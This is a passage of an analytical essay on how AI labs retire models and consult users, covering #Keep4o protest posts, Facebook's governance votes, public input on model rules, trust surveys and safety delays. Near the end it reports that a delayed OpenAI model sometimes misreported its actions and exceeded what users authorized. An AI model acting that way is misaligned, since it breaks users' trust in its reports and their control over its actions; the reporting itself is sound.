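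But the hidden limits fell on AI researchers, who are unusually well placed to find them in a system card and publicize them. Secrecy also made the outcome worse, because a researcher might have spent days relying on an answer without knowing it had been weakened. A biologist who sees that Fable 5 has switched to Opus can take the question elsewhere.

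## What users' posts show, and whom they leave out

Users who lost GPT-4o wrote tens of thousands of public posts about it, many with the hashtag #Keep4o. Researchers have used the posts to work out why people objected and what they wanted. Such posts are good evidence of what users complain about, including things a company would never think to ask about, but much weaker evidence of how many users share a complaint or whether a fairer procedure would have prevented it.

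### Lost choice and the language of rights

Lai collected 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts on X from August 6 to 14, 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and then restored it for paying users. Two researchers read every post. They found emotional attachment to the model in about 27 percent and practical dependence on it, for work or creative projects, in about 13 percent.

Some users who missed the model also accused OpenAI of violating their rights. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai suspected that this was reactance, and that losing the choice of model had turned private grievances into a protest about rights. To test this, Lai used software to search each post for phrases about lost choice, such as "can't choose," and for words about rights, such as "democracy." Rights language appeared in 27.7 percent of the posts that mentioned lost choice and in 14.9 percent of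 the others. The language of grief and betrayal was not significantly more common in posts about lost choice.

That pattern fits reactance, but it depends on very few posts.

| How the post described lost choice | Posts | Share with rights language |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% |
| Explicitly, as in "no option" | 41 | 14.6% |
| As coercion, as in "forced" | 31 | 51.6% |

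Posts that plainly stated that users could no longer choose were no more likely to use rights language than the rest. The rate was much higher only among posts about coercion, where 16 of 31 used it. Lai's percentages imply that 83 posts mentioned lost choice in any form and that 23 of these used rights language. Excluding the 31 posts about coercion leaves 7 of 52, or about 13 percent, which is slightly lower than the rate among posts that did not mention lost choice.

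Lai also measured both the supposed cause, coercion, and its supposed effect, rights language, from the words of the same post. The two word lists are separate but overlap in meaning. "Removed without consent" counts as a sign of coercion, and "consent" as a sign of rights language. An angry person may well use strong words from both lists, whatever caused the anger. Lai therefore describes the result as an association.

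The software also identified only 70 of the about 665 posts in which human readers found lost choice, which left nearly 600 such posts in the comparison group. The readers judged every post for both lost choice and rights language, so comparing those two sets of judgments would be a better test.

Finally, 28 percent of the posts came from the ten most active accounts, and 79 came from a single account. If one or two of these users often wrote about being "forced" and about their "rights," they could have written several of the 16 posts behind the main result.

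### What the posts demanded

Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. The AI model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. It identified 27,560 posts containing at least one specific demand, and a post could count in several categories.

| Demand | Share of posts making demands |
|---|---|
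| Accountability, such as explaining major changes and responding to users | 46% |
| Restoring or keeping access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Ending changes to the model's behavior, such as routing | 21% |
| More user control over the choice of model | 20% |
| An end to portraying users as addicted or delusional | 13% |
| Recognition of the rights or welfare of users or AI | 12% |
| Fair transitions, with reasonable notice and adequate replacements | 12% |
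| Long-term preservation, for example by publishing the model's weights | 4% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

The table suggests that these users cared about OpenAI's conduct at least as much as about getting the model back, but it probably understates the demand for access. Everyone in the collection had used a hashtag that means "keep 4o," and under Wu's rules a hashtag alone did not count as a demand. Someone who wrote "#keep4o" and then complained about OpenAI's silence would count only under accountability.

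Accountability is also a broad category. It includes calls for OpenAI to explain itself, which a better procedure could satisfy, and calls for it to take responsibility for the effects of its decisions, which would satisfy some people only if it brought the model back. The Swedish experiments also found that people tend to think worse of a procedure when the decision goes against them, so some of these writers might not have complained about OpenAI's openness if it had kept GPT-4o.

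Wu has not finished checking the coding. On a sample of 200 posts, five AI models and one human researcher agreed reasonably well about the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o, but nobody has checked the coding of people's demands in the same way. The four-point gap between demands for accountability and demands for access could easily disappear with a different coder, though demands for compensation would probably remain rare.

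In May 2026 the campaign's organizers sent OpenAI a formal proposal to restore GPT-4o for paying users or sell access to it as an add-on to existing subscriptions (#Keep4o Community, 2026). Subscribers would get a daily text allowance, perhaps four times as large at the higher price, so that OpenAI could control its computing costs. The model would receive no further updates, and developers would keep access through the API. The organizers also asked for a written response within three weeks.

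Apart from that deadline for a reply, the proposal is entirely about access. It includes no request that OpenAI consult users or give longer notice before it retires other models. GPT-4o had already been gone for three months, so a better procedure would have come too late for it. Still, the proposal suggests that the organizers would have accepted legacy access without any change in how OpenAI makes decisions, but would not have accepted such a change without legacy access.

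### The peak in February 2026

Posting peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement, so the notice and reasons OpenAI gave this time were evidently not enough to prevent a large protest. The notice and reasons did not necessarily make users angrier, because the peak could also be due to the loss now being permanent and the remaining users being more attached.

The number of posts is also a poor measure of anger. In August 2025 the hashtag was new, and many people complained without using it. By February the campaign had regular contributors who knew where to post. The average account in Wu's collection wrote about ten posts, so the total can rise because the same people write more often. Comparing the number of accounts that posted each day would help, but it would not show what share of the affected users had objected.

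Advance notice can increase the number of posts without making anyone angrier. Suppose 1,000 users each write one post whenever there is news about their favorite model. If the company removes the model without warning, they write 1,000 posts. If it announces the removal two weeks ahead, they write 2,000, half after the announcement and half on the day of the removal. A company that judged its procedure by counting posts would therefore rate giving notice as worse than giving none.

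### Attachment and blame

Users in different countries may describe the same loss differently. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts, mostly from X, written on August 8 and 9, 2025, just after GPT-4o disappeared. Naito classified 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones as expressing emotional attachment, for example by calling the model a trusted partner.

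Part of this gap comes from how people joke online. Almost a third of the English posts were memes, in-jokes and other material that fitted none of Naito's categories. Among the posts that did fit a category, attachment accounts for 91 percent in Japanese and 56 percent in English. Naito attributes the remaining difference to a more interdependent sense of self in Japan, but did not measure this. X users in the two countries may simply differ in age or in how they use chatbots.

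Only 7 of the 150 posts were mainly about matters such as how OpenAI governs its platform. Wu's results look very different, with accountability as the most common demand. But each post could belong to only one of Naito's categories, so a post that expressed both grief over GPT-4o and criticism of OpenAI would probably count under attachment. The campaign may also have shifted from grief in the first two days to arguments about accountability later. Naito uses the findings to argue for acting before users become attached, but 150 posts coded by one person with an AI model's help can't show when attachment forms.

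Losing an AI companion to an update was already a familiar subject in some communities. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) sorted posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners into six themes. One was coping with model updates and loss, alongside everyday subjects such as introducing one's partner and sharing pictures.

Members of the same MIT Media Lab group then studied how people make sense of such losses. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) started with 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums. They used an AI model to find posts about the end of a relationship with an AI, and closely read some 800 of them. Most of the posts the model found came from a forum about Character.AI.

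Many of these users thought of their companion as separate from the company's technology. After an update, they saw the companion as intact but trapped, or as something the company was destroying. One wrote, "They wiped [my companion's] memories of us and our bond." Someone who sees an update this way is unlikely to be reassured by a notice that few people still use the model.

Users' reactions also appeared to depend on how final the loss seemed. People who thought they could undo a change often kept trying to restore the companion, and some knew that the attempts were making them miserable. Those who thought the change was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. OpenAI may have encouraged users to keep trying by bringing GPT-4o back within days and then suggesting for months that it would stay for now. A company that has decided to retire a model permanently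 should therefore probably say so and avoid hinting at a return it does not plan.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also report that people who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. This would support a long period of legacy access, in which users could leave when they were ready, but people who choose to leave are probably readier to begin with. The paper also contradicts itself, because its summary table lists repeated attempts at repair as the usual response even among people who ended the relationship themselves or thought the loss was permanent. These ideas need to be tested by randomly assigning users to different kinds of endings.

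### Posts before and after a new model

Posts under a protest hashtag come mainly from people who object. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, 2026) avoided this problem by collecting 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, whatever opinion the posts expressed. An AI model classified the posts as positive, neutral or negative toward the system they discussed. For each OpenAI release, the researchers compared the 46 days before it with the 46 days after.

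| Release | Positive posts (percentage points) | Negative posts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

Negative posts about OpenAI's models increased greatly after GPT-5, and the earlier upward trend explains little of that increase. The share of negative posts had been rising by about 0.12 percentage points a week, which adds up to less than one point over 46 days.

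It is harder to tell why posts became more negative after GPT-5. Complaints about removed features and forced upgrades rose, but so did complaints about poor performance and inconsistent behavior. Other companies' releases show that users can become much more negative for reasons unrelated to losing an old model. After Claude 4.1, complaints about declining performance increased the most, and some of them were about a bug that Anthropic acknowledged. After DeepSeek R1, many new users ran into errors and outages, and negative posts rose more than they had after GPT-5, although the researchers had only 119 posts from before R1's release for comparison.

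When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it gave three months' notice of GPT-5's retirement, and posts became more favorable. But subscribers who preferred GPT-4o still had it, and OpenAI had designed GPT-5.1 to be warmer, as many people had asked. Users had lost less and received a product they liked better, so the improvement can't be credited to the procedure.

The dates of the comparison may also exaggerate the recovery. The 46-day period before GPT-5.1's release began on September 27, the day Turley confirmed that OpenAI was routing sensitive messages to other models, so it covers the weeks when users were angriest about routing. Opinion might have improved as that dispute died down, even without a new model.

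Rahimzadeh and colleagues warn that people who discuss AI on Reddit are probably more technical than other users and quicker to adopt new products. Their collection includes satisfied people as well as angry ones, so it is better than the #Keep4o posts for measuring changes in mood, but it still covers only people who chose to post.

### Whether newer models are less empathetic

Supporters of GPT-4o often said that its successors lacked its empathy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were revolting partly because of the newer model's "comparatively cold personality." OpenAI might have been able to reassure these users if they were mistaken, since they would have lost less than they thought. But if the newer models really were less empathetic, a better explanation would not have addressed the main complaint.

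Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the claim with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each conversation five times on each of three OpenAI models, which produced 2,100 replies. An AI system scored the replies from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
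| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy between the models were not statistically significant. The newest model was better at noticing that someone was in danger but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm was in acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

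These results weaken the claim that newer models care less about people's feelings, but they don't refute what users said. The test used GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o for subscribers. All three models also had instructions to "be warm," which could have hidden differences in their default warmth. The typical score was 9 out of 10, which left little room for one model to score higher than the others.

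The scoring also needs an independent check, because Keeman and Keeman used a tool made by the first author's company and did not compare its scores with those of human experts. Even if experts agreed with the scores, users might not, since a chatbot can recognize a person's sadness equally well in two replies that differ in humor, rhythm or affection.

### The users who did not post

According to OpenAI, 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, that would be 100,000 people, and Wu's 6,270 accounts would equal about 6.3 percent of that number. With 300 million daily users, they would equal about 2.1 percent.

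Even these percentages are probably too high. Wu counted accounts over eight months, and far more people must have used GPT-4o in that time than on any single day. Some of the accounts may also have belonged to sympathizers or to people who had lost access months earlier, and some may have been second accounts.

The share of all users who reject a decision is

*R* = *sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*

where *s* is the share of users who post about it, *p* is the share of those posters who reject it, and *q* is the share of silent users who reject it. Take *s* as 0.063, the higher estimate, and suppose that 95 percent of the posters reject the retirement. The result then depends almost entirely on the people who said nothing.

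| Silent users who reject the retirement (*q*) | All users who reject it (*R*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 100% | 99.7% |

The same posts are compatible with every row, and reading ten times as many by the same people would not narrow the range. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen GPT-4o users would estimate *R* to within about three percentage points if everyone answered.

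Users who mind a decision can keep quiet for many reasons, so a company can't assume that *q* is close to zero. Some do not have an account on X, and others doubt that a post would change anything. People who confided in GPT-4o about their depression may not want to explain in public why they need it. They may also fear ridicule, since 13 percent of the posts making demands in Wu's collection objected to how others portrayed GPT-4o's users. Users who were angry enough to cancel ChatGPT may have seen no point in protesting as well.

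Silence is therefore weak evidence that users accepted the change. But counting all silent users as opponents would also be wrong, because some were probably content and many may not have noticed the change.

The 0.1 percent figure is no better a measure of acceptance. Free users could not choose GPT-4o because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Many subscribers may have stayed with the default out of habit. After GPT-5 began switching automatically to a reasoning model when a question needed one, the share of Plus subscribers who used such a model each day rose from 7 to 24 percent, and the share of free users rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent, according to figures Altman gave in August 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Evidently, few people had been using the menu to pick a model that suited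 their question. Someone who never opened the menu in January 2026 may have preferred GPT-5.2, or may not have known that GPT-4o was still available.

The campaign's own survey, which began in December 2025, covered 645 people. According to the #Keep4o Community, 94 percent of users said that routing had reduced their trust in the platform. Among users with disabilities or health conditions who had tried other models, 95 percent said that those models could not replace GPT-4o. The campaign prepared the results for the justice departments of California and Delaware and for OpenAI, and its organizers used them to argue for the model's return.

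The survey is advocacy, and its percentages should not be taken to represent GPT-4o's users in general. People who care enough to complete a survey about the harm of losing a model are very likely to report harm. The organizers also compare GPT-4o's apparent mental health benefit to that of antidepressants. But antidepressant trials randomly assign people to receive the drug or not and then compare the two groups, while the survey asked users to recall how they had felt before, during and after their time with the model.

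The organizers' figures from X apparently come from the same posts as Wu's, so they are not independent confirmation. Their document, published three months before Wu's paper, also analyzes 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, with somewhat different categories. The organizers were also careless about dates. They wrote that the movement emerged in September 2025, although Lai had collected almost 1,500 posts with its hashtag from August.

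In the survey, 90 percent of autistic respondents said GPT-4o worked as a "cognitive bridge" for them, and many people with disabilities described it as an important accessibility aid. If even a small part of that is true of other users, retiring the model harmed some people far more than an average would suggest, and OpenAI's usage figure could not reveal that harm. OpenAI could find out by surveying a random sample of its users with disabilities, most of whom have probably never seen the hashtag.

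## Votes, consultations and surveys of trust

If users don't post their opinions, a company has to ask for them. Facebook once let all its users vote on its policies. AI labs have surveyed and interviewed thousands of people about how models should behave, but they have not let all their users vote.

### Facebook's votes

In early 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service, and users protested over who controlled the information they shared. The company restored the old terms and in April asked users to vote on new ones. According to *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012), a post by the privacy campaign group EPIC, Facebook's rules required a vote on any proposed change that drew more than 7,000 comments. The result was binding if more than 30 percent of active users voted, and advisory otherwise.

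Facebook held three votes.

| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | Over 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Share who backed Facebook's proposal | 74% | 13% | 12% |
| Facebook's users | 200 million | Over 900 million | Over 1 billion |
| Turnout | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Votes needed to bind Facebook | 60 million | About 254 million | About 300 million |

Facebook adopted its own proposal after every vote. Most voters supported the 2009 proposal, but they opposed both 2012 proposals by about seven to one. The December 2012 proposal included abolishing such votes.

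Facebook's rules made it easy for users to force a vote but almost impossible for them to win it. A vote required 7,000 comments, and that number stayed the same while the number of users grew fivefold. The number of votes needed to bind the company, however, grew with its user base. In December 2012, Facebook could still have adopted its proposal if 290 million people had voted against it. Users who supported the proposal could help it most by not voting, because any vote counted toward the turnout needed to make the result binding.

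After the 2009 vote, Facebook's general counsel said the company would consider lowering the 30 percent turnout threshold, according to ABC News' *Facebook's Terms and the Future*, but it had not changed three years later. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* quoted researchers who called the 2009 vote "democracy theatre" and thought it was meant to ward off future criticism.

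*Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012), Facebook's announcement of the last result, stressed that less than 1 percent of users had voted despite emails and notices in their news feeds. Low turnout is weak evidence that the others were content, because the documents were long and anyone who knew the rules could see that voting was almost certainly pointless. But the 88 percent of voters who opposed the changes can't be taken to represent all users, and neither can the people who posted about GPT-4o.

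The votes may not have been pseudo-voice. Schrage credited the seven-day comment period before the December vote, along with talks with regulators, for clearer wording on privacy controls and on how Facebook shared information with its affiliates. Facebook kept the comment period when it abolished the votes. It had complained that the old system "incentivized the quantity of comments over their quality," according to AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). That criticism was fair, because the number of comments determined whether a vote was held, but Facebook could have changed that rule and kept the votes.

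Protest had worked better than voting for Facebook users. EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012) reports that Facebook withdrew its new terms in 2009 after 150,000 users joined a protest group. Nearly four times as many people voted against the December 2012 proposal and lost. The turnout rule may have made them easier to ignore, since Facebook could say it had followed the procedure.

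The same rule would be even worse for retiring a model. OpenAI said that 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o each day, so a 30 percent threshold would require about 300 times as many voters as the model had daily users. Without a threshold, a well-organized group of fans could decide how the company uses computing power that everyone shares. A company could instead poll a random sample of all its users and a separate random sample of the model's users, and say beforehand how it would weigh the two results.

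### Writing rules for a chatbot

AI labs have mostly asked the public about a model's principles and kept the final decision for themselves. For Collective Constitutional AI, an early attempt published in 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants contributed over 1,100 statements, and Anthropic turned the most widely supported ones into a constitution, a written list of principles for training a model.

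The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own, but it put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small research model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in a standard test and was about as capable as the other. Neither model was a product, but Anthropic later used a disability rights principle from the exercise to train Claude 3.

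People therefore had some influence over a real model. Anthropic tested how the two research models behaved, but not whether users would more readily accept a chatbot's refusals if they knew the public had helped write its rules.

OpenAI's equivalent concerns its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had been running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed models' behavior and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All could read English.

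Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices, but did not comment on the Spec itself. OpenAI then had a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time.

Four answers form six pairs. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, people and the model agreed on nearly five of the six, whereas random rankings would agree on three. OpenAI acknowledged that the real agreement with the Spec may be lower, because GPT-5 had already learned from human preference data and could have drawn on that as well as on the written rules. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

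OpenAI tried two methods of turning these disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to participants' own. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' comments supported them. Only the researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognize an indirect hint of suicidal intent, but a researcher cannot read the answers of millions of users.

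Staff then decided which proposals to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. The company deferred or rejected other proposals, partly because participants had judged each answer in isolation. They had not considered, for example, whether a rule that seemed harmless in one conversation could allow mass political persuasion, or how a rule on erotica might affect children.

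The objection is reasonable, but it also shows how little the exercise let participants do. If OpenAI thought participants had overlooked a risk, it could have told them and asked again. It did not check its final proposals with them, and it conceded that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy." It published the results and data, but reported no measure of whether participants accepted its decisions on their proposals.

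### The Model Spec revision of October 2026

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains who controls the Model Spec. Any employee can comment or propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final version. Outsiders can give feedback through forms and public criticism, and OpenAI says it has made many changes as a result. In the terms of Thibaut and Walker's early experiments, this gives the public some control over the evidence but none over the decision.

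On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent, and removed most of its guidance on style. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reported that the company was asking the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that OpenAI promised to keep improving the document in response to feedback. Neither article mentions a public consultation on the draft.

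Inviting comments after publication is less of a problem for a rulebook than for a model's retirement, because OpenAI can revise the rulebook later, whereas users can only ask for a retired model back. Still, an earlier invitation might have brought out at least one objection before the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and thought many of the edits were improvements, but objected that OpenAI had treated the instructions "love humanity" and "be curious" as matters of style and dropped them as separate sections. OpenAI may have considered and rejected this objection, but outsiders had no chance to raise it beforehand.

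The Spec also leaves out the decisions that have upset users most. OpenAI explains that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, so writing all of it would still have given the public no say over when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The Spec could affect such a dispute indirectly, since it covers matters such as flattery and how warm a model should be.

### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

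For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude, through a tool that Anthropic had earlier tested on 1,250 professionals. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude asked what they would want from AI if they could "wave a magic wand," whether AI had brought them any closer to it, and how AI might develop in ways that went against their values. It then asked follow-up questions.

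Another version of Claude sorted the answers, and each person could raise several concerns.

| Concern | Share of people interviewed |
|---|---|
| AI is unreliable | 26.7% |
| People lose autonomy, for example when they are forced to adopt AI | 21.9% |
| Malicious use | 13.0% |
| AI is too restricted | 11.7% |
| AI is too agreeable and encourages delusions | 10.8% |

About as many people thought AI was too restricted as thought it was too agreeable. Making Claude challenge users' beliefs more often would probably please many of the second group and annoy some of the first. Consulting more people would not remove that conflict, but it might show Anthropic which restrictions caused the most trouble.

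Anthropic told interviewees beforehand that it would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. It did not ask about any pending decision, so the interviews let people express opinions but did not give them voice in the sense used in research on fair procedures. Anthropic said the results would inform how it builds Claude and had reinforced work already under way. It also planned a follow-up study of Claude's effects on well-being, but named no change to the model that resulted from the interviews.

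The people interviewed were also active users who had chosen to spend time talking to Claude, and some may have spoken more politely about AI than they would have to a human interviewer. People who had canceled a subscription over a lost model were probably less likely to take part.

### What the labs did not ask

Participants in these exercises were not asked whether a lab should retire a model, how much notice it should give, or what it should do for people who depended on the old one. OpenAI came close by accident in its August 2025 exercise, where one of the four answers to each request came from GPT-4o, a model it had removed from ChatGPT 20 days before publishing the results. But participants were judging single answers and would not have known that a model's future was in doubt.

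The methods also work well for writing general rules but less well for decisions about retiring a model. Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 both looked mainly for views that most participants shared, but a retirement usually matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to everyone else. Suppose 1 percent of users would be badly hurt by losing a model. A random sample of 1,000 users would include about ten of them, and their views would be discarded in a search for widely shared ones. A lab would have to recruit these users separately to learn what they think.

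### Whom the public trusts

The AI company Anthropic (2026) commissioned the largest recent survey of trust in AI companies. In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over whether they trusted various institutions to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The answers were weighted to match the population.

| Institution | Share who trust it to decide |
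|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result so unflattering to its own industry. The other 85 percent includes people who skipped the question or didn't know, so not all of them distrusted AI companies. The sampling error is only 0.6 percentage points, but it does not cover any difference between people who join an online survey panel and people who don't.

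The question is also much broader than who should decide how a chatbot behaves. People who don't trust AI companies to decide what happens to jobs or privacy might still think OpenAI is entitled to choose ChatGPT's tone or stop offering an old model. None of the surveys described here asked about those decisions separately.

The survey question closest to model retirement was how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about becoming dependent on AI expected significant disruption, compared with a third of those who did not worry. Since the worried respondents made up 56 percent of the sample, roughly a quarter of all respondents expected significant disruption. But these answers are about losing all AI, which is very different from having one model replaced by another.

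Trust in AI companies is also distinct from trust in AI. YouGov asked 1,099 adult US citizens in the spring, "How much do you trust artificial intelligence (AI) to…?" (*AI poll results*, 2026). Twenty-three percent answered a great deal or a fair amount for "make ethical decisions," and 32 percent did for "make unbiased decisions." Both figures are higher than the 15 percent who trusted AI companies, but the questions were too different for the gap to mean much.

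Comparing heavy users with other people is more informative, because researchers can ask both groups in the same survey about AI and who should control it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026. Respondents answered questions about AI's impact on the country over the next ten years, and whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

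| Use of AI in the past month | Expect a positive impact | Expect a negative impact | Government has done too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9% | 54% | 71% |
| Up to a few times | 14% | 40% | 70% |
| Many times or almost every day | 29% | 29% | 63% |
| Everyone | 18% | 39% | 68% |

Heavy users were three times as likely as non-users to expect AI to do good, but most of them still wanted more regulation. Anthropic found the same pattern among people who used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted AI companies more than other Americans did, yet 74 percent thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71 percent of the public. A lab therefore shouldn't assume that people who like or constantly use its product want it to make decisions about AI unsupervised. Frequent users may differ from other people in other ways, such as age and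 education, so the surveys do not show that using AI changes anyone's mind.

Public opinion on who should regulate AI is also unsettled. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation, 52 percent chose the federal government and 15 percent the states, but 33 percent were unsure. Many people probably have even less firm opinions about how a company should retire a chatbot.

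### Whether a different procedure would raise acceptance

The high trust in independent experts is consistent with Pan and colleagues' experiment on Facebook moderation, and suggests that outside review could make a lab's unpopular decision more acceptable. The Swedish experiments give less reason to expect this. People who say they trust experts may also trust them less after the experts approve the withdrawal of a favorite model.

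These surveys cannot settle the question because they gave every respondent the same version. A survey could instead describe the same model's retirement to everyone and randomly vary how the company reached the decision. Each group would read that the company decided alone, that it consulted users first, that independent experts reviewed the decision, or that a random sample of users voted for it. Respondents would then say whether they accepted the retirement and whether the company was entitled to decide.

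Such a survey, with 52,000 people split into four groups, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about two percentage points between any two groups. The retirement would be imaginary for most respondents, so the researchers should also recruit people who use the model every day.

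## Unpopular changes made for safety

A lab may believe a model hurts people and must be restricted, even though it knows users will object. A poll showing that users want to keep the model then does little to settle whether the lab should restrict it. Careful explanations probably still help, especially with the people who lose most, as the smoking ban suggested. But advance notice, openness and consultation can all be harder or more dangerous to provide when a lab makes a change for safety.

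### Models held back in late 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. According to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, the company had planned to release it in October, but the model did worse than before on two safety tests. It did not always report its actions accurately, and it sometimes exceeded what the user had authorized. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models.

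Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong." He wrote that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. News reports differed: Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delay to a release, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Subscribers could easily have been confused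 about what Anthropic was holding back and for how long.

Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released. They were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use.

Users should find it easier to accept a lab's decision not to release a model than a decision to retire one, because they don't lose anything they already use. But if labs raise their standards for new models, some of the models people already use may not meet them. A lab also might not discover a danger until millions of people have tried a model, and it would then have to withdraw something they value, possibly immediately.

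### The cost of notice

Long notice is one of the easiest ways to make a retirement fairer, but it also leaves people exposed to whatever the lab is worried about. Take an invented case in which 500,000 people use a model that causes one serious harm per million users a day. If the lab gives 14 days' notice, the expected number of harms during the notice period is

500,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 14 = 7.

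A user who objects to a sudden withdrawal is in effect asking the lab to accept those seven harms. But a sudden withdrawal can also hurt people, as Replika's unannounced update seems to have done. Suppose removing the model today would lead to 10 serious harms among distressed users, and two weeks' warning and some support would reduce that to 5. The lab could also keep the model running with temporary limits, such as closing it to new users and routing the riskiest conversations elsewhere. Suppose these limits prevent 80 percent of the daily harm.

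| Choice | Harms during notice | Harms from losing the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw today | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 days' notice | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 14 days' notice with temporary limits | 1.4 | 5 | 6.4 |

With these numbers, ordinary notice is worse than no notice, but notice with temporary limits is better than either. So the best reply to the objection is that a lab can often restrict the dangerous uses immediately and still give notice for the rest.

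The answer also depends on what people use next. If they switch to a model that causes 0.4 harms per million users a day, whether from the same lab or a rival, keeping the old one for two weeks adds only 4.2 harms. Ordinary notice then results in 9.2 harms in total, fewer than immediate withdrawal. A lab will rarely know such rates precisely. At a tenth of the assumed rate, 14 days' notice results in 0.7 harms, and at ten times the rate it results in 70, so finding out how dangerous the model is matters more than debating a few days' difference in notice.

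Temporary limits can also become an excuse for delay, as some critics thought they did with Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome. After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in February 2000, some patients developed ischemic colitis, in which reduced blood flow damages the intestine. The FDA responded with stronger warnings, including a leaflet that pharmacists had to hand out with every prescription. On August 31 the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the agency to remove the drug immediately. The group thought the leaflet had served as an excuse for keeping Lotronex on sale.

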